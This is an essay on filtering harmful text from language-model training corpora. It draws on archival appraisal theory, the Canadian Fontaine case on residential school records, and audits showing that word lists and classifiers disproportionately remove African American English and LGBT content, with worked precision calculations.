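Much of the text that mentions hatred or violence, such as a news report of an attack or a historian's explanation of a massacre, does no harm of these kinds. Mendu and colleagues built a classification around this difference, labeling a page Toxic if it promotes or carries out harm, Topical if it discusses a harmful subject without promoting it, and Safe if it is unrelated to any harmful subject. They apply the labels to five subjects: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-harm. Their Toxic label therefore covers more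 than abusive language, such as a guide to fraud.

Researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label a million pages each from Common Crawl and two filtered corpora drawn from it, C4 and FineWeb.

| Corpus | Toxic, all subjects | Topical, all subjects | Toxic, hate and violence | Topical, hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
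| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

On these figures, C4 contains about nine pages that discuss hatred or violence for every page that promotes it. A filter that caught every Toxic page on the subject but also flagged only one in nine Topical pages would therefore remove about as many Topical pages as Toxic ones.

C4's word list seems to have worked much better on pornography than on hatred. Toxic sexual pages make up 2.2% of Common Crawl and 0.5% of C4, while the share of toxic pages on hate and violence is no lower in C4 than in the unfiltered crawl. C4's builders also removed many ordinary pages, which would raise the share of whatever remained, and labelling errors have a large effect on such low rates. Still, many hateful pages evidently contain none of the listed words.

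The labels are least reliable for hatred. Two experts labelled 491 test pages by hand, with an agreement score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Measured against their labels, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.61 on toxic hate and violence. About a quarter of the pages it flagged were not toxic, and it missed roughly four in ten of the toxic pages. Mendu and colleagues attribute the errors to pages that report a hateful incident or statement without endorsing it, as the court judgment does.

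They then trained a much smaller classifier, HarmFormer, on GPT-4o's labels. Its precision on hate and violence was 0.59 and its recall 0.44, compared with 0.92 and 0.88 on sexual content. These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, so mistakes HarmFormer learned from GPT-4o don't lower them. The work covered only English, and they had not yet trained a model on text filtered this way.

The distinction is still worth making because simpler measures ignore it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes a "report card" for corpora that includes how often listed harmful phrases occur per million tokens. This rate is quick to compute and easy to compare across corpora, but a threat counts the same whether a forum user makes it or a judge quotes it.

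### Classifying the specimens

| Document | Does it express harm or discuss it? | Kind of harm | Who could be harmed, and how | Main reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum thread | Expresses it | Toxic expression; exposure, if it gives the family's address | People whom a model abuses in its output; the family, if a model or a published corpus reveals the address | Evidence of how people voice hatred |
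| Court judgment | Discusses it, with long quotations | Exposure, if it identifies the family | The family, through output or a published corpus | Information about the case; evidence of abuse beside a judge's reasoning |
| Postcard caption | Neutral wording on a card that people sold as a souvenir | None from the wording alone | Probably nobody, unless a model repeats the caption as if the scene were ordinary | Information about the lynching; evidence that people traded in such pictures |
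| Memoir | Uses slurs with affection | Exposure, if it names friends without their consent | The friends, through output | Evidence of how a community talks; information about one life |
| Laboratory protocol | Neither | Hazardous knowledge | Victims of someone whom a model helps, through its capability | Information for legitimate researchers |

None of the five is likely to be illegal to hold, though the protocol could be in some countries, depending on its contents. A word list would catch the memoir's slurs, but they are probably its least harmful feature. The caption's words only identify a scene, and a reader has to know that people bought the card as a souvenir to see what it shows about them. A classifier given only the caption can't take this history into account.

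Sorting text by intent can leave dangerous instructions in the corpus. Mendu and colleagues treat ethical hacking tutorials as Topical and would preserve them, although attackers can learn from them too. By that standard, the protocol should also stay, since its author meant no harm. A builder who wants to exclude it needs a filter that detects the dangerous steps themselves, whatever the author's intent.

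## Choosing the level at which to decide

Corpus builders who have named the harms they want to prevent can look for them in whole websites, single documents or passages within a document. Archivists faced a similar choice. They used to start from the records, but by the early 1990s some had concluded that there were too many records and started instead from the offices and activities that produced them.

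### Why archivists stopped judging records one by one

In *Documentation Strategy*, Cook describes one archivist at the National Archives of Canada who had to appraise the records of a federal job-creation service, among other duties. The service had 1,004 offices and produced about three million case files a year. Reading a single year's files at one minute each would have taken 25 years.

Cook also thought the older method was circular. Archivists derived criteria from the values they found in some records, then looked for the same values in other records. Bailey, in *From the Top Down*, adds that the method made it too easy to keep records, because every record is evidence of some action and contains information somebody could use. She worked at the same institution. Before 1991, government departments largely chose which records came up for appraisal there. They tended to submit the bulky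 case files that were filling their storage rooms, and the files of senior officials often went unexamined.

A toxicity classifier can be circular in much the same way, because it finds more text like its labelled examples. Builders who rely on it alone may never discover kinds of abuse the labellers did not see.

### Macroappraisal

Cook's alternative was macroappraisal, in which archivists appraise the functions and offices that create records before they look at the records. Canada's National Archives began to use it in 1991. Cook (2001), in *Appraisal Methodology*, sets out the official procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

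1. Rank the functions. A function is something that government does, such as paying pensions. Archivists judge its importance from the laws behind it, its staff and budget, and its effect on the public.
2. Find the offices where the most important functions take place.
3. Find out where the public deals with those offices, and whether daily practice departs from official policy.
4. Form a hypothesis about which records, and how many of them, would document the function well enough.
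5. Test the hypothesis on examples of the records. Archivists start with published reports and policy files, go on to databases and manuals, and leave individual case files until last.

The aim is "sufficient evidence", which is much less than all of it. When a federal commission took land from the front yards of 1,000 homeowners to widen a road, it produced over 100 metres of case files and one thick file summarizing what had happened to each owner. Under Cook's guidelines, the archives would normally take only the summary file.

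Bailey found a similar shortcut for pension records. The board that heard final appeals began each of its files with complete copies of the original application and all later paperwork. By keeping the board's files, the archives could document the whole process without storing routine cases. Similarly, a court judgment that quotes a racist thread could document the abuse in a corpus without the thread itself, since the judgment contains both the abuse and an account of it. But this shortcut introduces a bias, because appeal files overrepresent people whose claims the government refused, and judgments would overrepresent abuse serious enough to reach a court.

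The last step, checking the records, proved essential. Bailey began one appraisal expecting to keep samples from the large databases behind the government's benefit payments. After several weeks examining them, she discovered that a policy division had already extracted the useful statistics, and she recommended keeping none of the data. Looking at the records changed her hypothesis to some degree in every one of her macroappraisals. A Dutch project called PIVOT skipped this step. It selected government activities and then took all the related records unseen, which Bailey considers a mistake.

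In *Macro-Appraisal*, Beaven, another Canadian archivist, accepts the method but disputes the assumption that important functions produce valuable records. In his experience, some major functions yielded very little of value, while minor offices produced "archival crown jewels". Even when a function is clearly important, an archivist can't tell from that whether to keep 1% of the files or all of them. The method also didn't save labour during appraisal, and Beaven expected any savings to come later, in storage and processing. He estimated that no more than a dozen of the roughly 35 archivists appraising the government's textual records applied the method consistently.

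Beaven thinks macroappraisal works best at the extremes, and perhaps best of all for identifying large blocks of worthless records. The archives approved destroying routine financial records, which made up at least a tenth of everything the Canadian government held, without opening a file for the project. But it could rely on fifty years of disposing of such records without protest. The archives still uses a version of macroappraisal that stresses context over content, according to Library and Archives Canada's *A brief history of the LAC macroappraisal methodology for government records*.

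### Documentation strategy

Macroappraisal starts from one government, whereas Samuels (1986), in *Who Controls the Past*, started from a topic. Her example was the American moon landing. NASA coordinated the work, private companies built equipment and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed the guidance system. No single archive holds the project's records, and Samuels did not think one should. She wanted archives to plan together what each would keep.

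Under Samuels's documentation strategy, archivists first choose a topic and set its limits, then appoint advisers and find an institution to host the work. They study what information the topic requires, and only then select records and find institutions to keep them. Her concern was "less what does exist than what should exist". If records are missing, the group may arrange for someone to create them, for example by recording interviews. The group also decides what to leave out, so a strategy for the history of computers might document every first-generation machine but only the most important later ones.

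Cook objected that the choice of topics for documentation strategy would always be disputed, and that archivists would duplicate one another's work where topics overlapped. He accepted the strategy only as a supplement, for finding private papers that an appraisal of institutions had missed. Cox, in *The Documentation Strategy and Archival Appraisal Principles*, replies that its supporters had always meant it to supplement other methods. Abraham (1991), in *Collection Policy or Documentation Strategy*, doubts that it differs much from an ordinary collecting policy.

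The five projects that Malkmus (2008) compares in *Documentation Strategy* had mixed results. Two tried to document whole places, western New York and metropolitan Milwaukee, and stalled. The New York group spent most of its two years convening experts and surveying existing records, and never reached a plan. The participating archives in Milwaukee struggled to catalogue what they already had and declined to adopt a common collecting policy. Projects on modern physics and on gay and lesbian religious groups did much better. Malkmus concludes that the approach needs a narrow topic, a committed host and advisers from a community that knows the subject. Five cases can't establish this firmly, but it plausibly explains why the Milwaukee project failed.

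### What a page loses without its neighbours

Both methods assume that archivists can tell where a record came from, and so depend on the rule of keeping each creator's records together. Natalis de Wailly set out an early version of the rule in an 1841 French circular, according to the Society of American Archivists' *respect des fonds* entry. Before that, French archivists had often rearranged records by subject.

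The rule matters because one document rarely contains a whole transaction. *On Impartiality and Interrelatedness* describes how modern offices spread a single procedure over many documents, so that keeping only some of them breaks the connections that gave them meaning. Harassment can be spread over several posts in the same way. One forum user posts a family's surname, another names their street, and a third suggests that somebody visit them. A classifier that scores the posts separately may rate all three as harmless, although a moderator who reads the thread will recognize a threat.

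The source of a page can matter as much as its thread. The Duluth caption might appear word for word both on a museum's website, beside an explanation of the lynching, and on a site that celebrates it. Dates also matter, because a term that was ordinary in a 1920 newspaper may be an insult today. A model that learns the term without a date has less evidence that it is old-fashioned.

Common Crawl records each page's address and the date it collected the page, which may be decades after someone wrote it. Builders usually train on the text alone and shuffle the documents, so a reply ends up far from the post it answers, if both remain in the corpus. Builders can use the address and the thread for filtering before they discard them, and this takes little computation compared with training.

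Judging text by its provenance can also obscure who wrote it. According to a draft standard quoted in the University of Melbourne's *Provenance, Context and Description*, the traditional rule favours whoever accumulated the records and often misses their more complicated origins. A forum has an owner, but thousands of people wrote it, including some who argued with racist posters. If a corpus builder treats the forum as the work of one creator, all of those people's words are attributed to the owner.

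### Sites, documents and passages

A builder who judges whole sites can consider who runs each one and what people use it for. A small research team can review a few thousand large sites and reuse the resulting list for every later crawl, although the web has tens of millions of smaller ones. One wrong decision affects everything on a site. These errors are worst on platforms that host millions of unrelated writers, where it is better to judge each forum or blog separately. Site decisions can also protect text. For example, a builder who approves a court's website in advance can exempt its rulings from word-list filters.

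A classifier that scores whole documents can take into account the argument around an offensive phrase. Because it has to run on billions of documents, most builders can't afford to use the most capable models. It tends to err on documents that mix harmful and harmless text, because it must keep or remove each one whole.

Judging each passage separately keeps the harmless parts of a mixed document. It requires many more decisions, though the amount of text to score is about the same, and the builder must decide whether to close or mark the gaps left by removed passages. The classifier also has the least context at this level, so it is likely to separate a quotation from the reply to it. This level suits the laboratory protocol best, because only some of the protocol's steps are dangerous. Some researchers filter hazardous knowledge token by token.

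### An invented forum

A hypothetical forum has 100,000 threads of ten posts each. Of these threads, 30% are abusive, 5% rebut the abuse, and 65% are about other things, such as football. Each abusive thread has eight abusive posts and two harmless ones. Each rebuttal thread has three posts that only quote the abuse and seven that answer it.

The builder can block the forum, score whole threads or score single posts. Suppose the thread classifier flags 90% of abusive threads, 40% of rebuttal threads and 2% of the others. The post classifier flags 90% of abusive posts and 90% of quotations from them, because a quotation scored alone looks the same as the original. It also flags 1% of all other posts.

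| Invented forum | Block the site | Judge threads | Judge posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts removed, of 240,000 | 240,000 | 216,000 | 216,000 |
| Quotations of abuse removed, of 15,000 | 15,000 | 6,000 | 13,500 |
| Answers to abuse removed, of 35,000 | 35,000 | 14,000 | 350 |
| Other harmless posts removed, of 710,000 | 710,000 | 67,000 | 7,100 |
| Rebuttal threads left whole, of 5,000 | 0 | 3,000 | about 5 |

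Blocking the forum removes all the abuse, but 70% of the threads it removes are not abusive. The two classifiers remove equal amounts of abuse. The post classifier removes only about 7,000 harmless posts and answers, compared with 81,000 for the thread classifier, but it leaves almost no rebuttal intact. If its errors are independent, nearly three-quarters of the rebuttal threads lose every quotation, and the model is trained on objections to text that is no longer there.

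The thread classifier discards two in five of the rebuttals, which is easy to miss because its precision is 89%. The assumed rates are also generous, since GPT-4o missed a much larger share of the hateful pages in Mendu and colleagues' test.

Different assumptions would change the ranking. If 98% of the threads were abusive, blocking the forum would lose little, and this is the kind of extreme case in which Beaven trusts macroappraisal. A builder can first estimate the abusive share to within about five percentage points by reading 400 random threads, which would take less than seven hours at a minute each.

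A builder can also judge text at one level and remove it at another. A classifier could read each post together with its thread, then remove only the abusive posts and keep quoted abuse that somebody answers. This would take more computation, but it seems the most promising option for forums in the middle range.

### A documentation strategy for harm

Block lists and classifiers only subtract. A builder who followed Samuels would first list what the model must recognize, and then check that the filtered corpus still contains examples of it. For racist abuse in English, the list might begin like this:

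| What the model should recognize | Possible sources | How filtering could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Slurs used to abuse someone | A limited number of forum threads | Any effective toxicity filter removes most examples |
| Threats made by hints, without slurs | Threads kept whole | Removing single posts breaks up the exchange |
| Abuse that someone quotes and condemns | Court judgments, rebuttal threads | A classifier mistakes the quotation for abuse |
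| Slurs used with affection | Memoirs | A word list removes the whole book |
| Neutral words on a hateful object | Museum and archive catalogues | The caption survives without its explanation |

With such a list, the builder of the invented corpus would notice that only five whole rebuttals were left, which they could not learn by counting the remaining abuse. The builder could then restore some threads, license court judgments or pay people to write new examples, much as archivists record interviews to fill a gap.

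The list should also include what the builder will deliberately exclude from the corpus. General descriptions of a poison's danger may be enough for a model to recognize a request for help with it, in which case the builder can leave out the working steps.

Malkmus's cases suggest keeping each list narrow. "Harmful text" is as unmanageable a topic as western New York, but coded racist threats on English-language forums might be manageable. Cook's objection also applies, because people will disagree about which harms belong on the list. The Milwaukee effort failed because Samuels's plan depended on many archives changing what they collected, but a single company can draw up a list for its own corpus and check it after every change to the filter.

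## Deciding whose judgment counts

A company that draws up its own list of harms is also deciding whose idea of harm to use. Archivists have long argued over whether the office that made the records or the archivist who receives them should have the final say over what survives. Since the 1970s, archivists have also argued that appraisal should reflect the values of the society that produced the records and the views of the people they describe.

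### The office and the archivist

Jenkinson left appraisal to the office that created the records, and the best argument for his choice is that this office knows best what the records were for. Authors of web text have the same advantage. The transgender memoirist, for example, can say with authority that she uses the slurs affectionately. But people are poor judges of the harm they do to others. The owner of the racist forum, for example, would presumably keep every thread.

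A trained archivist can compare records from many offices and, in Schellenberg's scheme, consult specialists. A corpus builder can likewise look across the whole collection and call in a chemist or a historian.

Relying on an expert's judgment raises the question of where the expert's standards come from, an objection the German archivist Hans Booms made in 1972. Two of his colleagues had proposed at a 1957 conference that archivists rank government agencies by importance. The highest constitutional bodies came first, and most subordinate offices would not have sent the archives anything. Booms thought his colleagues had merely adopted the state's opinion of itself. Another colleague argued that human demand gives a document its value, but in practice this meant demand from historians, whose interests keep changing. Model builders who choose text by its effect on test scores have a similar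 problem, because whoever wrote the tests has already decided what matters.

### The values of the time

Booms argued that only society could make the selection legitimate. He concluded that archivists should judge records by the values of the people who lived when the records were made. Those values can be researched, unlike the needs of future historians, and using them keeps archivists from imposing their own.

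Booms first hoped to find society's values in the public opinion of the period, provided that people had been free to express it, but this was hard to put into practice. About twenty years later, in *Überlieferungsbildung*, he kept his basic premise but approached those values through the functions of the offices that created records, much as Canada's macroappraisal did.

Booms's test is most useful for filtering old text. It would help a builder recognize that a journalist in 1920 meant no insult by a term that readers now find offensive. It is less useful for judging harm, because a model that repeats the term today will offend people whatever the journalist intended.

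Relying on the majority's values can also skew what an archive keeps. In 1920, people openly bought the postcard of the Duluth lynching. An archivist guided by what most white residents thought important might keep the card and never look for letters from the victims' families.

### The people whom the records describe

*Participatory Appraisal and Arrangement for Multicultural Archival Collections* (Shilton and Srinivasan, 2007) proposes that archivists appraise records with marginalized communities instead of on their behalf. The argument is based on knowledge as much as fairness. Archivists have long held that they must understand a record's creator to judge its value, and a community's members know that community best. Outsiders may not even recognize some of its records, such as the performances that can create cultural memory among the Yolngu, an Aboriginal people of Australia.

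Shilton and Srinivasan's main example is the Southeast Asian Archive at the University of California, Irvine, whose archivist consulted Vietnamese, Cambodian and Laotian residents about what to collect. They call the archive a success because it collected what the community valued most. That is a reasonable aim, but they don't compare the result with what an archivist working alone would have chosen.

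Participatory appraisal includes oppressed people in the discussion. In 2019, the archival scholar Michelle Caswell went further with feminist standpoint appraisal, which gives their perspective extra weight. It draws on the philosophical idea that people without power often understand a society better than those who run it, since they have to know both their own world and the one that dominates them. Caswell wants archivists to prioritize records that oppressed people made and can use, and to be open about their own social position.

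Both approaches would probably keep the memoir in the corpus, because transgender readers would recognize how its author uses the slurs, while a labeller who had seen those words only as insults might not. But both approaches face serious objections.

A community seldom has a single view or an obvious representative. The Irvine archive served people from three countries who had come to the United States by different routes and for different reasons. Organized members are also easier to hear than others. Shilton and Srinivasan attribute the Chicano archives at two other University of California campuses to demands by students and scholars in the movement of the 1960s and 1970s. These collections hold what the activists considered important, and a farm worker who never attended a meeting had little influence on them.

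Consulting communities also takes a lot of work. Archivists draw salaries, but the community members they consult often don't. With hateful material the work is also unpleasant, because the people best able to explain a slur are those it was meant to hurt. The Society of American Archivists' *participatory archives* page quotes Shilton and Srinivasan's admission that their method is "particularly labour-intensive" and beyond most archives. More recent projects are also slow. For *Archiving the Arts*, the South Asian American Digital Archive and researchers in Los Angeles spent three years studying how arts organizations led by people of colour look after their records. Their survey reached 113 organizations, whereas a corpus can draw on millions of websites.

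### Survivors' testimony in Canada

A Canadian dispute shows how difficult it is to respect the people in the records even when everyone agrees that their wishes matter. From the 1860s to the 1990s, Canada required more than 150,000 First Nations, Inuit and Métis children to attend residential schools, which churches ran and the government funded. Thousands suffered physical, emotional or sexual abuse there. Under a settlement reached in 2006, survivors of serious abuse could claim compensation through the private Independent Assessment Process. They had to describe the abuse in the first person and identify the people they accused, and everyone who attended a hearing signed a confidentiality agreement. In *Canada (Attorney General) v. Fontaine* (2017), seven judges of the Supreme Court of Canada decided what should happen to the files.

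The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which the same settlement had created to document the schools, wanted the files kept as government records. It argued that reconciliation needed "knowledge, not destruction", according to the legal newspaper Law Times. The federal government and the National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation, which holds the commission's archive, supported the commission and called the files essential to the history of the abuse.

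The official in charge of the claims process wanted the files destroyed after a period in which survivors could choose to save their own. The Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations chiefs nationally, also favoured destruction, as did several Catholic organizations, including some that had run schools. Their reasons differed. On appeal, Catholic organizations argued that nobody should archive a file without both their consent and the survivor's, but the court rejected this argument.

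Walker (2026), in *Resolution calls for AFN to reverse position in IAP court case*, explains that the Assembly thought survivors might never have come forward without the promise of confidentiality, and that it didn't trust the government to look after the files. It wanted any files the court preserved to be redacted, sealed for at least 100 years and held by the National Centre, because under federal control the history might undergo "alteration, minimization or reinvention".

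In 2014, Justice Paul Perell of Ontario had ordered the accounts destroyed after 15 years, during which each survivor could choose to have their own preserved. LawNow quotes his reason: "It is the survivor's story to tell or not tell". Justice Sharpe of the Ontario Court of Appeal disagreed and held that federal archives law applied. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld Perell's order. The judges accepted that it might go against the wishes of survivors who had died before anyone offered them a choice, but considered this "a lesser injustice" than disclosing accounts that most survivors had expected to stay private. A law review comment, *In Defence of Canada (Attorney General) v. Fontaine*, supports the ruling and argues that some of its critics misrepresented it.

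The outcome then depended on whether survivors heard about their choice. Indigenous experts and psychologists recommended in-person meetings. In 2018 Perell approved a plan without such meetings because he feared they would compromise confidentiality. According to *Feds launch new IAP notice program* (Walker, 2026), the plan relied on about four months of advertising in 2019, a website and information packages for Indigenous communities. Only 34 survivors, all living outside Canada, received letters. By November 2026, 109 of more than 38,000 survivors (less than 0.3%) had preserved their records.

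This figure doesn't show that the rest wanted their files destroyed. *Only 34 Survivors received letters about Residential School record destruction* (Walker, 2026) describes one survivor who couldn't remember receiving a letter or an email and wasn't sure how to save his file. Others may well have heard the advertisements and decided to do nothing. Nobody can tell from the figure how many survivors belong to each group.

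The files are due to be destroyed on September 19, 2027. In November 2026 the federal government announced a second round of advertising, again without letters to survivors in Canada. McLeod (2026) reports in *Almost too much to contemplate* that a private company will destroy the files and that the artist Carey Newman hopes for a law to save them. The Assembly of First Nations may also withdraw its support for destruction. Chief Rosanne Casimir of Tk'emlúps te Secwépemc has drafted a resolution that would do this, press for a delay, and have independent reviewers search the testimony for information about children who died or disappeared. Walker reports that the resolution needs 60% of the votes at an assembly on December 6 to 10, 2026.

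Walker's reporting is the fullest recent account, but she is personally involved. She works on a project about these records, and *Who is protected by the destruction of Indian Residential School records?* (Walker, 2026) describes how learning that a priest had abused her late father at a residential school made her want to understand him. The court's order leaves the choice to each survivor, so it doesn't recognize the interest that relatives like her have in the files.

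The court's answer to who speaks for a community was good in one respect, because it gave each survivor, rather than the Assembly or the government, control of their own file. But when few survivors respond, a default chosen by a judge determines the outcome in nearly every case.

Corpus builders usually choose the opposite default and include a page unless someone objects. Most authors never learn that their work has been copied. Desai and colleagues note that the builders of Dolma invite people to request the removal of personal information. This is better than offering no way out, but a small number of requests would not show that people consent, just as 109 preserved files do not show that survivors want the others destroyed. The friends the memoirist names, for example, probably don't know that they could request removal.

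The case applies only partly to web text, because the judges were enforcing a promise of confidentiality and nobody promised the forum's users that their public posts would stay private. The closest match is private material that ends up online against someone's will, such as leaked medical files or the harassed family's address. The person exposed has the strongest claim to decide whether such material is used, and a builder who can't ask them should leave it out.

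### Whose judgment filters contain

Corpus builders who consult no one still rely on other people's judgment. The word list used to filter C4 came from Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, whose staff had compiled it to keep embarrassing words out of search suggestions. The list is sensible for that purpose, since little is lost when a harmless suggestion is hidden. Removing whole documents is a much bigger decision, and no one had asked Shutterstock's staff to make it.

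When a classifier is used, the judgment that counts is that of the people who labelled its training data, or of the model that did. Desai and colleagues point out that toxicity detection is usually based on the assumption that everyone recognizes the same text as toxic and can do so without its context. The labeller may be another company's model, as GPT-4o was for HarmFormer.

Quality filters also depend on taste, though less obviously. WebText used Reddit users' votes as its standard, and later builders often looked for pages that resembled Wikipedia or other text they considered good. In 2022 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues tested a copy of the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter tended to give higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not match other reasonable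 measures of quality, such as whether a news source was factual. The filter had been trained to recognise text like its makers' preferred sources, and it favoured wealthier districts without being designed to.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, examined how newer filters treat African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak. "He be driving", for instance, means that he drives habitually. They ran 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality on equal numbers of web texts in this variety and in what they call White Mainstream English. Thirteen filters gave the mainstream texts higher average scores, which makes those texts more likely to be kept. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as a model of good text, so a prestigious standard doesn't always produce this bias. The study compared scores without applying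 each filter's actual threshold, so it doesn't show how many documents a builder would lose.

C4's word list removed 37% of the documents that a classifier identified as African American Language, compared with about 8% of documents overall. Filtering with the list reduced the corpus from about 395 million documents to about 365 million, and the documents identified as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604.

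These counts are rough, because the classifier often mistook lists of search terms and rappers' names for African American Language. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers trained in linguistics judge a sample of 1,054 texts from C4. The speakers found recognizable features of the variety in fewer than half of the texts the classifier had picked out. Of the filtered texts that did have these features, they thought 51% had probably not come from a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating Black speech on social media.

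The word list removed many texts that the speakers considered unsuitable. But of the texts that passed it, the speakers still judged 28.9% inappropriate for a model to write and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. A builder using the list could therefore lose a great deal of genuine speech while still keeping caricatures.

The three speakers' agreement score, which would be 0 by chance, was 0.62 on whether a native speaker had written a text, 0.19 on whether a model should be able to write it, and −0.02 on whether it reinforced a stereotype. Three linguistically trained people are a very small sample of a community of millions, but the result is a warning for anyone who plans to ask "the community" what to exclude. Members may share a language and still have quite different opinions about how a machine should use it.

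### Participation with billions of documents

A corpus is too large for any group to read, but people outside the company can help make the decisions that a filter repeats billions of times. They can help write its criteria, label cases that people disagree about and check samples of what it removes. BigScience did some of this for ROOTS, where fluent speakers helped set the filters' thresholds for their own languages. However, the participants were mostly researchers, and fluent speakers of a language are not necessarily targets of its insults.

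Suppose a filter flags 80 million documents, and a builder pays twelve panelists to review some of them for 40 hours each. At two minutes per reading, the panel has time for three people to read each of 4,800 documents, or 0.006% of those flagged. A random sample of 1,200 flagged documents would be enough to estimate the share that the panel considers wrongly flagged to within about three percentage points. The panel could spend the rest of its time on documents near the threshold, and engineers could retrain the classifier on its labels. At $40 an hour, the panelists would cost $19,200, a small fraction of the cost of training a large model.

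Random samples work badly for rare kinds of text. By Deas and colleagues' count, a random sample of 1,200 documents from C4 would include about one in African American Language. The builder would have to search for more, but the speakers judged the classifier usually used for this to be wrong more often than right. Speakers should therefore help find the text as well as judge it, for instance by suggesting forums, oral histories and local newspapers.

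If three panelists agree no more often than chance on whether a text is a stereotype, a majority vote turns their disagreement into a label that looks certain. It is better for the builder to record the split and decide in advance how to handle divided cases. When the only concern is that a text might offend someone, keeping it is a sensible default because a model needs varied examples.

The questions put to a panel need to be specific. Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. The same users may want a chatbot to understand them when they write in their own variety of English. A panel asked only "Should a model learn this?" can't express both preferences.

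The older objections to participation apply to panels too. Advocacy groups know the issues and can bring people together, but a panel chosen only from them would favour people who are already organized. A builder could fill half the seats from such groups, draw the other half at random from volunteers, and replace some members each year. Panelists should be paid and free to skip material that upsets them. They also need authority, such as the power to block a threshold that removes too much of their community's writing, so that the builder can't collect their advice and ignore it.

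Panels would not suit every specimen. Transgender readers are well placed to judge the memoir, and Black historians and Duluth residents are well placed to judge what explanation the caption needs. For the forum thread, a builder might ask members of the group it attacks and moderators who have to recognize such abuse, but only the family should have a say over its own address. The laboratory protocol could be used to harm anyone, so no community has special knowledge of the danger. Chemists and biologists can estimate what the steps would enable, but they also benefit from models trained on such material, so someone outside their professions should help decide how much risk is acceptable.

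## Measuring what a filter removes

After people agree on a standard for harmful text, builders still have to check whether their filter follows it. Harmful documents are rare, so a filter that seldom makes a mistake can still remove more acceptable text than harmful text.

### Why most of the removed text can be acceptable

Suppose a crawl contains a billion documents, and 10 million of them (1%) are harmful. A filter flags 90% of the harmful documents (its recall) and 2% of the acceptable ones (its false-positive rate).

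- Harmful documents flagged: 90% of 10 million, or 9 million.
- Acceptable documents flagged: 2% of 990 million, or 19.8 million.
- Precision, the harmful share of everything flagged: 9 ÷ 28.8, or about 31%.

More than two-thirds of the removed documents are acceptable. But the filter cuts the harmful share of the remaining corpus from 1% to about 0.1%. A builder with plenty of text might gladly give up 2% of the acceptable documents for that reduction.

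The trade-off looks worse if the mistakes fall mostly on certain people. Suppose a group wrote 10 million of the documents. Only 1% of these are harmful, as elsewhere, but the filter flags 6% of the acceptable ones, perhaps because it misclassifies the group's slang as abuse. It then flags 90,000 harmful documents and 594,000 acceptable ones, a precision of 13%. The group's share of the corpus falls only from 1% to 0.96%, so a builder who checked only the finished corpus would probably miss the problem. The lost documents would also be the ones with the most slang, so the model would be trained on the group's writing mainly where it resembles everyone else's.

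Precision also depends on how common harmful text is. If h is the harmful share of the crawl, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = rh / (rh + f(1 − h))

The same filter, with r at 90% and f at 2%, gives very different results on a billion documents as h changes:

| Harmful share | Harmful documents flagged | Acceptable documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.8 million | 20.0 million | 8% |
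| 1% | 9 million | 19.8 million | 31% |
| 16.5% | 148.5 million | 16.7 million | 90% |

The lowest share is Mendu and colleagues' estimate for Common Crawl pages that promote hatred or violence. The highest comes from *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024), which measured toxic language in ten corpora. Depending on the corpus, the share of documents containing it was 1% to 16.5% using a classifier and 0.01% to 16.6% using a taxonomy of toxic language. Builders who don't know h, the harmful share of their corpus, can't calculate their filter's precision from its recall and false-positive rate.

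They also can't use a precision figure measured on another corpus. Elazar and colleagues also searched for phone numbers with a fixed pattern and checked 100 matches per corpus by hand. Of those matches, 92% were phone numbers in C4, compared with 9% in The Stack, a collection of computer code.

Builders can raise a classifier's precision by raising the score at which it removes a document. If a higher threshold cut the false-positive rate to 0.2% and recall to 60%, precision would rise to 75%, but 4 million harmful documents would stay in the corpus instead of 1 million. Anthropic adjusted its threshold to trade off safety against usefulness when it filtered pretraining data.

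Audits often report how much of each group's text a filter flags, but this doesn't measure how often the filter is wrong. The filter above flags 6.84% of the imagined group's documents, and 13% of those flagged are harmful. It would flag the same share of another group's documents if its false-positive rate for that group were the ordinary 2% and 5.5% of the group's documents were harmful, but then 72% of the flagged documents would be harmful. Someone has to read the documents to tell these situations apart.

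### The word list behind C4

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without its word list and studied the roughly 30 million documents that the list removed. They sorted documents by variety of English with a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The list removed 42% of the documents that the model assigned to African American English and 32% of those it assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English and 7.2% for everything else.

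These are flag rates, and Deas and colleagues found the labels unreliable when native speakers checked some of them. The gap between 42% and 6.2% is too wide to ignore, but part of it may come from spam and imitation.

Dodge and colleagues then sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, religion or infant care. The clusters group documents by topic, so they don't measure harm. A racist essay may well fall in a cluster of political documents.

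Of the 22 kinds of identity term tested, words for sexual orientation had the strongest association with removal. In a random sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed same-sex relationships. This suggests the list removed many documents by mistake, though most of those in the sample were the sort its users wanted to remove. With so few documents, either percentage could be off by more than ten points.

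Google's T5 took its English vocabulary from the corpus filtered with the list, so it had no entry for "sex" and split the word into "s" and "ex".

Dodge and colleagues advised corpus builders to stop using word lists. Several later builders turned to classifiers, some of which are still in use. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, uses two toxicity classifiers from Dolma.

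### Filters since C4

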